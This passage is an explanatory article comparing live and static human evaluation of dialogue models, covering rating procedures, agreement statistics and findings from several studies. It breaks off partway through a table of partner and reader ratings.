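# Interactive and static human evaluation of dialogue models: what live conversation adds to rating fixed transcripts

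## What separates live evaluation from rating a transcript?

Human evaluation of a dialogue model means asking people to judge how well it converses. Researchers rely on it because open-ended chat has no single correct reply. A program can check whether a booking system reserved the right table, but there are many good replies to someone who has had a long day. Automatic scores that compare a reply's wording with a reference answer track human opinion poorly. In live, or interactive, evaluation, the evaluator talks with the model and rates it during or after the conversation. In static evaluation, the evaluator rates existing text and cannot influence it.

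In live evaluation, the model's reply can change the next message it receives. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, describes a static test as a collection of pairs, each made of a dialogue history and a target reply, that all exist before the model responds. In a live test, the next message comes from a probability distribution P(next message | history, model's reply). A model that asks a clarifying question therefore finds out what the person wanted in a live test, but gets no answer in a static one. MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues, is static by this standard because the second question stays the same however the model answers the first.

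### The 2020 count, and what "static" has meant since

*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) reviews 20 papers, published since 2018, on chatbots that converse about anything and have no task to complete. Sixteen used static evaluation and two used live evaluation, including one that used both. Static evaluation was attractive because reading an excerpt takes less time and effort than holding a conversation.

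Finch and Choi suspected that rating transcripts, the cheaper method, was also less reliable. They argued that because casual chat has no goal beyond pleasant social contact, only the person talking with the model can judge whether it succeeded. Outsiders can at best estimate that person's satisfaction by projecting their own opinions. This argument is convincing for satisfaction, which is a state of the participant, but less so for other things that evaluators rate. Readers can see that a model contradicted itself or got a date wrong, and if they have time to scroll back, they might catch such errors more often than someone who is busy thinking of what to say next.

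They also objected that a rater cannot detect repetition or a poor memory from a single reply. That objection concerns how much the rater sees, so showing a complete transcript (the full record of a finished conversation) largely answers it, but does not address the objection about satisfaction.

The two objections need to be kept apart because researchers use "static" for different procedures. Finch and Choi meant rating one model reply at the end of a dialogue between two humans. In the same year, *Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) applied the word to any judgement by someone who took no part in the dialogue, and treated the choice between rating one reply and rating a whole conversation as a separate matter. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) uses it for complete dialogues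 about films, which 124 crowdworkers (people paid per task through an online platform) read and rated. *SPHERE* (2025), an evaluation card for human-AI systems, uses "static" only for tests in which neither a human nor a language model does the judging, such as an ordinary benchmark run. A claim that static evaluation misses something may therefore be true of only some of these procedures.

Recent surveys are far larger than Finch and Choi's, but they don't classify evaluations by whether the evaluators talked to the system. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long generated texts. Dialogue was the largest group, with 40 papers. Yes-or-no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and other numerical scales in 21%. Among papers that reported the number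 of annotators, the typical number was three. Mei and colleagues answered 37 questions about each paper, but none was whether the evaluators had talked to the system. In *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort methods by what produces the score: human annotation, automatic metrics, a mixture, or a language model acting as judge.

These surveys contain no modern equivalent of the sixteen-to-two split, but they do show that human evaluation of any kind is becoming less common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the proportion with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the proportion that used a language model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. Dialogue papers were somewhat more likely than others to include human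 evaluation. In at least one applied field, human evaluation appears to be entirely static. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a systematic review of studies on empathy in patient care, found that every evaluator was an observer rather than the person who had asked the question.

### The choices inside the two labels

A researcher who picks "live" or "static" settles several things at once that could vary separately.

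One difference is who wrote the earlier turns. A turn is one message by one speaker, though some researchers count a message and its answer together, a pair that Deriu and colleagues call an exchange. In a fixed context, other people usually wrote the earlier turns and the model adds a single reply. To get a score for a whole dialogue, *ComperDial* (2024) had a model reply at each of seven points in an existing dialogue, then asked evaluators to score the seven replies together. The evaluators were not scoring a conversation that had actually taken place, because the existing dialogue supplied the history for each reply.

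Live evaluation also needs someone or something to take the human side of the conversation. This can be a user with a real purpose, a recruit playing a part, a second copy of the model, or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to act like a person. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), a study of customer-service chatbots, used simulated users and also recruited six people to play customers with assigned queries. The recruits decided for themselves whether to answer the chatbot's questions, while the simulated users sometimes gave stock refusals.

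A participant rating comes from the person who had the conversation, a reader rating comes from someone who only read it, and one conversation can receive both. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), workers rated dialogues they had just held. Three outsiders then answered the same questions about the same dialogues, with instructions to judge as if they were the users. Müller and colleagues gave their reader raters similar instructions. Readers who follow such instructions have to guess at another person's experience, and how accurate their guesses are is an empirical question.

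Whether an evaluation is live or static, evaluators can judge each reply or the whole conversation, and can give a score or choose the better of two. *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) reports two live evaluations of emotional-support chatbots. In one, fifty undergraduates held conversations of at least eight turns with randomly assigned models and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. In the other, four graduate students saw replies from two models at every turn and picked the better one, which then became part of the conversation. The second method gives many more judgements per conversation, but the history soon mixes replies from both models, so neither model has to sustain the conversation alone.

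### One conversation under five arrangements

Suppose Nora tells a chatbot that Biscuit, her nine-year-old greyhound, howls when she leaves for work. The chatbot asks how long he is alone. She answers that he is alone for six hours and that a neighbour has complained. The chatbot suggests leaving the radio on, but Nora replies that she tried that and it made him worse. The chatbot then recommends a puppy class and a radio for the quiet hours.

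| Arrangement | Who wrote the earlier turns | Who speaks the human side | Who rates | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply to a fixed context | Usually two other people | Nobody, once the model has replied | A reader | A dog owner's chat with a friend, plus one model reply |
| Finished human-model transcript | Nora and the model | Nora, in the past | A reader | All six messages, including the second radio |
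| Self-chat transcript | The model, on both sides | A copy of the model | A reader | A conversation about a dog that nobody owns |
| Live conversation from a seed | The researchers supplied the opening | The evaluator | The participant | The supplied opening, then replies to his or her own messages |
| Open live conversation | The evaluator and the model | The evaluator | The participant | Replies to a problem of his or her own |

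For a fixed-context test, suppose Nora had written to a friend and the researchers cut the exchange off after the neighbour's complaint. The model then suggests the radio, which is sensible, so the rater has no reason to mark it down. The later blunder cannot happen because nobody is there to say that the radio failed. The researchers could cut the dialogue later, after Nora has rejected the radio, and the model might then make a mistake. But the friend would have written all the earlier replies, so the rater would learn little about how the model behaves after several replies of its own.

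The outsider reading the full transcript can see that the radio comes up twice and that the puppy class is for a nine-year-old dog, but not how much Nora minded. She may have given up in irritation, or she may have ignored the word "puppy" and gone to look for a trainer.

In a self-chat, the model also plays Nora. The model's Nora may well accept the radio with thanks, and the conversation then continues politely without the one remark that exposed the weakness. Deriu and colleagues describe an earlier method, ACUTE-EVAL, in which people read two self-chats side by side and say which model did better on a given question. In their own method, *Spot The Bot*, different bots talk to each other, and readers mark each speaker as human, bot or unsure.

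In the seeded version, the researchers supply Nora's first message and the model's question about hours, and Tom, a recruit without a dog, continues the conversation. He has to make up the six hours and the neighbour. If he also makes up the failed radio, he will experience being ignored, which no reader does, although he doesn't have a howling dog at home. The supplied opening gives every evaluator the same starting point but makes the conversation somewhat less natural.

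The open live conversation is the only one in which Nora talks about her own dog and rates the help she got. Many studies fall between Tom's position and hers. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), 13 trained judges held 223 conversations with a system that the website did not identify. They wrote every message on the human side and then rated their own conversations, but their topics, all about Microsoft's cloud service Azure, were chosen at random. *BotEval* (Cho, Gowda and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source toolkit that can handle much of the work of organising such conversations on crowdsourcing platforms.

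### How to read the scores

A Likert scale asks raters how far they agree with a statement such as "the chatbot understood me", typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers also use the name loosely for any rating from 1 to 5. Averages are easy to compute, but they are hard to compare between papers because the scales differ. Finch and Choi found fluency scales that ran from 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Papers also use "fluency" to mean different things. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (Liang and Li, 2021) collected 105 papers from 2016 to 2020, counted more than 27 criteria, and found that nearly half of the "fluency" ratings actually concerned grammar or naturalness. Raters also differ in strictness, so one person's 3 can be another's 4.

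A win rate summarises pairwise comparisons between models. Deriu and colleagues calculate model A's win rate against model B by dividing A's wins by the total wins of both models, ignoring ties. If A wins 45 comparisons, B wins 30 and 25 are ties, A's win rate is 45/75, or 60%. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives 57.5% instead. A high win rate shows only that a model beat its opponents, which may have been poor.

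Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no such pattern) to 1. If a reader scores every conversation exactly one point lower than its participant did, the correlation is 1, even though the two never gave the same score. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists Pearson correlation, the usual version, among methods that people apply to rater agreement although it was not primarily meant for that. A constant gap doesn't affect how models rank, but it matters when a team wants to know whether a model is good enough to release.

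Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after allowing for luck. The formula, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains it, is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the share of cases on which the raters agreed and Pe is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Take two readers who sort 100 conversations into good and bad and agree on 80. If each calls half of them good, chance alone gives 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If each calls 80 of them good, chance gives 68%, and the same 80 matches yield a kappa of only 0.38. Geijer and colleagues warn for this reason against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms. Finch and Choi's own figure gives a sense of a low value. One of them rated 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, and agreed with the users on high against low quality with a kappa of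 0.22, which works out at about 60 matches where luck would give 49.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give it as

α = 1 − Do / De

with Do the disagreement observed and De the disagreement expected from random rating. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; below 0, the raters disagree systematically. By the customary thresholds, 0.80 is satisfactory and 0.67 is the least that supports even tentative conclusions. Raw percentages look much kinder. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), human annotators gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, and alpha was 0.585.

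Ratings of conversations often fall well below that. Müller and colleagues obtained alphas between 0.14 and 0.28 for the 18 qualities their readers scored. They did not dismiss the ratings, because people can disagree about a conversation without anyone being wrong. Mei and colleagues note that an agreement score cannot show whether raters disagreed because their opinions differed or because the instructions were vague.

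Kappa and alpha are also hard to apply to live evaluation because both need at least two ratings of the same conversation, which normally has only one human participant. Researchers can ask outsiders to rate the transcript afterwards, or have many people talk to the same model and check whether the average score stabilizes. Even if the outsiders agree closely, the participant may have formed a different impression.

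## What does rating one reply in a fixed context miss?

A model that adds one reply to other people's dialogue never has to continue from its own mistakes. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, describe a chatbot they trained on film scripts. In the fixed context, someone says "you're weird" and the chatbot reasonably says sorry. In a live chat, a person told the same chatbot that they felt sad, and it answered "no". When the person insisted, it said sorry twice and added that it didn't want to know. The person then called it weird, and it said sorry again. These last two lines match the fixed example word for word, and a rater who saw only them would have no reason to object.

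### Two averages

Both methods produce an average score for a model m. The static score is

S(m) = E[ q(h, r) ], with h ~ D and r ~ m(· | h)

E stands for the expected value, the average over a very large number of draws, and "~" means "drawn from". D is the dataset of dialogue histories, h is one history, r is the model's reply to it, and q(h, r) is the rater's score for that reply in that context. The live score is

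L(m) = E[ Q(τ) ], with u ~ U and τ ~ (m, u)

U is the population of people who might talk to the model and u is one of them. Q is the score for τ, the conversation that u and m create together. If x stands for the person's messages and r for the model's replies, then τ = (x₁, r₁, x₂, r₂, …, x_T, r_T) for T exchanges, and the probability of a particular conversation is

Pr(τ | m, u) = ∏ u(xₜ | hₜ) · m(rₜ | hₜ, xₜ), for t = 1 to T

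Here hₜ is everything before message xₜ, u(xₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the person writes xₜ, and m(rₜ | hₜ, xₜ) is the probability that the model replies with rₜ. From the second exchange on, hₜ contains the model's own replies, so a bad r₁ can affect x₂, r₂ and everything after them, but the model cannot change D.

If evaluators score every reply and the researchers average the scores, Q(τ) is the mean of q over the T replies. The live and static scores then use the same measure and differ only in where the histories come from. Evaluators who give one score to the whole conversation can also penalize faults that no single reply contains, such as a string of friendly questions that leads nowhere.

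S and L can differ widely for a bot that repeats itself. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) made a trivial program called GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". In fixed contexts, crowdworkers labelled 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. Suppose GenericBot replies seven times in a live chat, and people accept its first reply at the same 70% rate but reject the rest as repeats. Its live score is 0.70/7, or 10%, while its static score is still 70%. The live figure is invented, but the gap has a general cause. D never contains GenericBot's previous replies, so every "I don't know" looks like the first.

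Adiwardana and colleagues could catch GenericBot without a live chat by also asking whether each reply was specific to its context, which none of GenericBot's were. That question identifies bland replies but not repeated ones. A bot that knows one good joke could tell it in every context where someone asks for a joke and pass each time.

Fixed contexts do give every model the same input, which makes the comparison controlled. *One Battle After Another* (2025) acknowledges this advantage while criticising fixed contexts. In live tests, one model may get dull partners or harder questions, sometimes because of what it said earlier.

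### Did conversation make the difference in 2019?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried both methods on the same chatbots. They mainly proposed an automatic score for self-chats, but they also wanted to show that live human evaluation was necessary. They trained three network designs separately on film scripts and on casual Reddit conversations, which gave them six baseline models. They then made a modified version of each, in which the part of the network that tracks the conversation also had to predict the emotion and meaning of every message.

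In the live arm, people talked to one chatbot for at least 3 turns, then rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on 7-point scales. Each chatbot received between 36 and 56 ratings, for a total of 565. The modified versions scored significantly higher on the sum of the five scales (p = .003, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise if the modification had no effect).

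In the static arm, crowdworkers read a short context with two possible replies, one from a baseline model and one from its modified version. They picked the better reply or declared a tie. Depending on the pair of models, 27% to 39% of quality judgements were ties. Agreement between workers was low, with a median kappa of 0.176 for the film-script models and 0.120 for the Reddit models. Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded that the static results were noisy and hard to interpret, and that this strengthened the case for live evaluation.

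I'd expect some of that contrast to vanish under a fairer comparison, if "fairer" means giving both groups the same questions.

 

The live and static evaluations differed in format as well as in interaction. Live evaluators scored whole conversations on five scales that had no "tie" option, and the significance test pooled all twelve chatbots. Static raters made a three-way choice about a single reply, and the researchers reported those results one pair at a time.

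The live ratings are also noisy for individual pairs, and the 90% confidence intervals for quality overlap in all six. Only one pair differs clearly on quality, and only in the static ratings, where a modified film-script model won 40.8% of comparisons and lost 24.5%. In every pair, the modified version won more static quality comparisons than it lost, which matches the direction of the live results. The low kappas in the static ratings can't be compared with agreement in the live ones, because each live conversation had one rater, although Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that some live raters were significantly more generous than others. In a cleaner experiment, readers would have scored single replies on the same 7-point scales, and those scores would have also been pooled.

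The diversity ratings are better evidence. Static raters saw only one reply from each chatbot, so they could not judge diversity, which was the scale, of the five, on which the chatbots differed most in the live arm. Average diversity there ran from 2.7 to 5.0, while average quality ran only from 2.0 to 2.9. However, readers with complete transcripts could also have judged diversity.

### When the model's own answers replace the correct ones

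Question answering makes the effect of conversation history easier to isolate, because answers are right or wrong. In the usual test, a model answers a list of questions that one person asked another about a passage. Before each new question, the model sees the correct human answers to the earlier ones, even if its own answers were different. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared this test with live conversation for four models: BERT, GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD.

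Crowdworkers asked a model 8 to 12 questions about a passage they could not see. Afterwards they read the passage and marked the answers, and two more people checked the marking. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions and answers. The automatic tests used F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer.

| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
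| Human-written history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Model's own history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own history, questions rewritten (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Live conversation (% correct) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

BERT moved ahead of GraphFlow in the live test, and ExCorD's lead over HAM almost disappeared. The scoring had also changed from word overlap to human judgement, so this comparison alone can't show that the history caused these shifts. The second row gives better evidence, because Li and colleagues kept the old questions and the F1 score and replaced only the human answers in the history with the model's own. All four models scored lower, and BERT again moved ahead of GraphFlow.

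The live reversal also happened because the models influenced what people asked. The passage could not answer 34.6% of the questions people put to BERT, against 20.6% for GraphFlow. GraphFlow usually offered some answer, even a wrong one, which gave people something to follow up. BERT recognised 95.2% of unanswerable questions, against GraphFlow's 72.5%, but answered only 75.9% of the others correctly, against 83.2%. With GraphFlow's mix of questions, BERT would have scored about 79.9% overall at these rates, below GraphFlow's 81.0%. BERT's live win thus depended partly on the questions its own behaviour attracted. Whether that should count in its favour depends on whether users would behave the same way.

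Using the model's own history may also make the next question stop making sense. One dataset conversation asks for a band's first song and then asks "How did it fare?" If the model failed to name a song, "it" refers to nothing. In 100 conversations with ExCorD, 23% of the questions became invalid in ways like this. To repair such questions, Li and colleagues proposed a program that works out what each pronoun or similar phrase refers to under the human history and under the model's history. If the two differ, the program puts the intended name into the question. In a manual check, 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid, and it found 72% of the invalid ones.

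The repair brought the ranking into line with the live one, but so did using the model's own history without rewriting. ExCorD also kept a large lead over HAM that live evaluators did not find. When Li and colleagues compared pairs of models passage by passage, every automatic method matched the live verdict less than 70% of the time.

### Meena's two tests

Adiwardana and colleagues, who built the chatbot Meena at Google, already had a fixed test of 1,477 contexts of one to three turns each. They added live chats because the results of a fixed test depend on how its makers choose the contexts. Their contexts were mostly small talk and the kind of question judges ask in Turing tests. In the live chats, crowdworkers could talk about anything for 14 to 28 turns, counting both sides.

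In both tests, people judged whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies labelled sensible and the percentage labelled specific. This comparison is therefore better matched than the one from 2019, although readers labelled the static replies and participants labelled most of the live ones.

| | Fixed contexts | Live chats |
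|---|---|---|
| Humans | 82% | 86% |
| Meena, with improved reply selection | 74% | 74% |
| DialoGPT | 51% | 48% |
| Cleverbot | 44% | 56% |

The static and live scores mostly agree, except that Cleverbot, an older chatbot, overtakes DialoGPT in the live chats. Adiwardana and colleagues suspected that Cleverbot could steer a live conversation towards topics it handled well, and that it gained from greetings and goodbyes, which it consistently got right. So control over the conversation can raise a model's score as well as lower it.

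Meena also had a fault that its matching scores did not reveal. In about a third of live chats, the basic version began to repeat itself towards the end. In one, it explained that a scarecrow won an award for being "outstanding in his field", then reused the punchline for a chicken and a mouse. A context of three turns is too short for this kind of repetition to develop. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a rule that discards replies that share long word sequences with earlier ones, and the live score rose from 74% to 79%.

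### Do current models still suffer from their own history?

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks with checkable answers and split each instruction into pieces. In an example from their 2025 preprint, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the facts, at most one per message.

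Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks and found that the average score was 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause. Over ten runs of every task, the models' 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between their 90th- and 10th-percentile scores more than doubled. A single conversation may therefore give an evaluator a poor idea of how a model usually performs.

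The models often proposed a complete answer before they had the facts, then built on it after the facts had proved it wrong. One experiment suggests how much this lowers scores. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message, but 76.6 when it received the same list at the end of a piecemeal conversation, even though the scoring credited its best attempt at any point.

No person took part in these conversations, and few people reveal exactly one fact per message. Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, though they think real users, who misunderstand things and give up, would expose more unreliability. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later tested newer models and found that the decline had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

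*RMTBench* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, measures the fixed-context problem more directly by comparing conversations that contain a model's own earlier replies with conversations that contain preset ones. The preset replies raised the scores of five models by an average of 4 points. Small models benefited especially, because the preset replies gave them good examples to imitate.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, had received an instruction in pieces. They replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had each model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which is about a seventh of the average loss from getting the instruction in pieces.

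That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required commands to other software, but fell by 0.133 on programming, where an earlier draft may well be useful. On tasks with a pass or fail result, the deletions turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Li and colleagues also replayed the user's messages unchanged, so their experiment leaves out the other half of the live mechanism, in which different replies might have led the person to write something else.

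Earlier messages may matter less in ordinary chats. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations with chatbots and estimated that 36.4% of users' follow-up messages could stand alone. When they replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, another language model often judged the next reply to be as good as before or better. A fixed context therefore loses little when a message is self-contained, but it loses more when someone is revising a plan or correcting an error.

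### Faults that need several turns

A short conversation is enough to show whether a leading model answers everything with "I don't know". Fixed tests can go out of date quickly. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that newer models almost always passed one set of test dialogues within a year of its release, but that questioning adapted to their replies still exposed failures.

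Models still repeat themselves, but in a different way. Huang and colleagues found that models given their full earlier replies sometimes rehash them instead of addressing the new request. Models also carry over details that no longer apply. In one conversation, a user asked for code to analyse data with one method, then later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the old code, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. A rater who saw only the second request could not have discovered this weakness.

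Models' forgetting also takes time to appear. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which models build websites through conversation, found that Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns and much worse in later ones. Gupta and Siegel, in *MultiChallenge Update*, describe a benchmark for related abilities: following earlier instructions, using facts from earlier in the conversation, staying consistent, and reliably editing successive versions of a text.

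Follow-up questions can also change the measured gap between two models. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the third, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to less than 9. Later questions may be harder, so the models' own replies may not have caused the drop. *TurnWise* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single message.

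Sometimes the problem is outside the language model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined systems that search for documents before answering. Every search method gave worse results on average when the question came in pieces, partly because the pieces led the search to different documents.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants can use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 remained correct in all three conversation conditions on 76 of 100 items, while the open models declined more, by amounts that varied widely.

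## Do people who had the conversation rate it differently from people who read it?

People who had a conversation often rate it differently from people who read it, and the gap is wider on some questions than on others. To measure the gap, researchers save finished conversations and ask people who took no part in them to answer the same questions the participants answered. Both groups rate the same text, so any difference must come from the raters.

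### Four chatbots, rated twice

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) started with 1,920 conversations between crowdworkers and four chatbots designed to show empathy. Each participant was given an emotion and a description of a situation, positive in half the cases and negative in the rest, and played someone in that situation for six turns. Participants then scored the chatbot's politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and good sense from 1 to 5, and rated the conversation overall on a 3-point scale.

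In October 2023, Svikhnushina and Pu had three readers answer the same questions about each transcript. They rejected a quarter of the submitted work because the readers who did it had taken a suspicious amount of time or contradicted themselves. The remaining readers still barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

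Both participants and readers rated some chatbots higher than others, but the differences were clearer in the participants' ratings. The F statistic, which compares the variation between groups of scores with the variation within them, was 258 for participants and 85 for readers. Participants' ratings also depended on whether the situation was positive or negative (F = 43, p < .001), and the gaps between chatbots changed with the situation. Neither effect was significant among readers, whose F for positive versus negative situations was 0.87.

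Noisy ratings can hide a real effect, but if noise had shrunk this one in the same proportion as it shrank the differences between chatbots, the readers' F would still have been about 14, which is highly significant. Playing someone in distress or someone with good news apparently changed how participants judged the chatbot, in a way that readers did not detect.

For individual conversations, the readers' scores correlated with the participants' at only 0.32. Svikhnushina and Pu concluded that outsiders' ratings do not reflect users' experience well and recommended giving priority to participants' ratings.

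### How can the correlation be both 0.32 and 0.97?

The same paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between the two groups' average scores for the systems, rather than their scores for single conversations. The published p-values are consistent with a comparison of eight averages of 240 conversations each, probably for the four chatbots in positive and in negative situations.

A simple model shows why averaging makes such a difference. Suppose a participant's score is b + e and a reader's score is b + f. Here b is the chatbot's general quality, and e and f are everything peculiar to that conversation and that rater. Assume that e and f are unrelated and have the same variance v, and write B for the variance of b. The correlation between averages over n conversations is then

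r(n) = B / (B + v/n)

For single conversations (n = 1), a correlation of 0.32 means v is about 2.1 times B. With n = 240, the formula gives 0.99. In this model, readers can't tell at all why one person's chat went better than another's with the same bot, yet their averages match the participants' averages almost perfectly. So readers' averages can follow the participants' averages closely (0.97) even when readers can't reliably tell what a particular person thought (0.32).

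The correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because one chatbot with unusual scores can produce a high Pearson correlation. Suppose participants give four bots 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.0, and readers give them 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 and 3.5. The Pearson correlation is 0.98, although the readers ranked the three weaker bots in reverse order. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.2. In the real data, only one chatbot's scores from readers differed significantly from the others', and the Spearman correlation between system averages was 0.61, which was not significant (p = .11).

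The 0.32 is also less damning than it looks, because the readers disagreed so much among themselves. Müller and colleagues, who studied readers of film-recommendation dialogues, give a formula for the reliability of an average over k readers:

reliability = V / (V + N/k)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between dialogues rather than from the raters. One reader's satisfaction score had a reliability of 0.30, and an average over about five readers reached 0.69. Ratings of how human the recommender seemed were less reliable, at 0.12 for one reader and 0.41 for the average.

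If alpha is a rough estimate of one reader's reliability, each of Svikhnushina and Pu's readers had a reliability of 0.11 on the overall rating, and the average of three readers had about 0.27. Such scores can't be expected to correlate with anything above √0.27, or 0.52. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.32 by 0.52 gives about 0.6, which is roughly what a very large panel of such readers might have reached. Much of the apparent gap between participants and readers therefore comes from disagreement among the readers.

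### GPT-4 as the reader

Svikhnushina and Pu also gave the transcripts to GPT-4, which predicted the participants' ratings better than the human readers did.

| Correlation with participants' ratings | Human readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations (Spearman) | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| System averages (Pearson) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| System averages (Spearman) | 0.61 | 0.83 |

GPT-4 had help from its instructions, which came from Svikhnushina and Pu's earlier paper, *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting* (2023). The paper explains how to turn knowledge of what people want from a conversational partner into a prompt, and its method had already reached a system-level correlation of 0.95 on the same set of chatbots. Human readers might also have done better with such detailed instructions.

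Even so, GPT-4 had only the text, so the transcripts must have contained clues to the participants' opinions that the human readers missed or weighed differently. Experiences that leave no trace in the text can therefore explain only part of the readers' failure.

A language model may also do well because its judgments are more consistent than those of a small panel of people. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of readers compared 175 pairs of dialogues and judged which system the user would find more satisfying. The two readers gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189. Two language models matched individual readers' answers 59.0% of the time on average. Readers chose ties far more often than the models did, but the gap remained when ties were excluded, with 65.1% agreement between readers and 76.3% between models and readers.

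### Did the moderator change anyone's behaviour?

Readers do better on some questions than on others. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, tested five bots meant to calm heated arguments by talking to the person who caused trouble. Two used Cosmo-XL, a dialogue model trained to encourage considerate behaviour. The other three were GPT-4 with different instructions, one of which was to use Socratic questions. Crowdworkers played the author of a controversial Reddit comment and exchanged three messages each way with a bot.

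Afterwards, each participant answered four questions on a scale from 0 to 4. Two were about whether the bot's feedback was specific and fair, and two were about whether the bot had made the participant more cooperative and more respectful. Four other people then read each finished conversation and answered the same questions.

Readers gave the GPT-4 bots about the same scores as participants had for being specific and fair, but gave all three significantly lower scores for making people cooperative and respectful. Readers gave higher scores to the Cosmo-XL bots, which participants had rated worst, so the differences between the bots shrank.

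Cho and colleagues inferred that what people write does not show how far a moderator has influenced them. The ratings support this better than a general drop would, because the GPT-4 bots did not lose points for specificity and fairness. They should have if the readers had paid little attention and drifted towards the middle of the scale. Readers can check the text for specific feedback, but they have to guess whether someone has softened.

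I am less convinced by the further claim that reader ratings cannot reflect how effective a moderator really is, because it assumes the participants' reports are correct.

 

The participants were playing characters, and nobody checked how they behaved in a later argument. They also reported more influence from the moderator when they liked their character (a correlation of 0.37 for both cooperation and respect), although liking the character has little to do with the moderator. The study cannot show whether readers underestimated the bots' effects or participants exaggerated them.

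GPT-4's ratings were closer to the readers' than to the participants' on all four questions. This is consistent with its success with the empathetic chatbots, because a model can rate more like readers than participants and still predict participants' ratings better than another reader would.

### What partners notice in a game

An older experiment better shows what each group pays attention to. In *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, He, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) had people and bots play a game in which two players each have a private list of friends and must find the friend they share. After each game, human players rated their partners from 1 to 5. At least five readers then rated each player from the transcript.

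| Rated by | Quality | DynoNet (new neural bot) | StanoNet (simpler neural bot) | Rule-based bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Cooperation | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Readers | Cooperation | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Partners | Human-likeness | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Readers | Human-likeness | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Partners | Correctness | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
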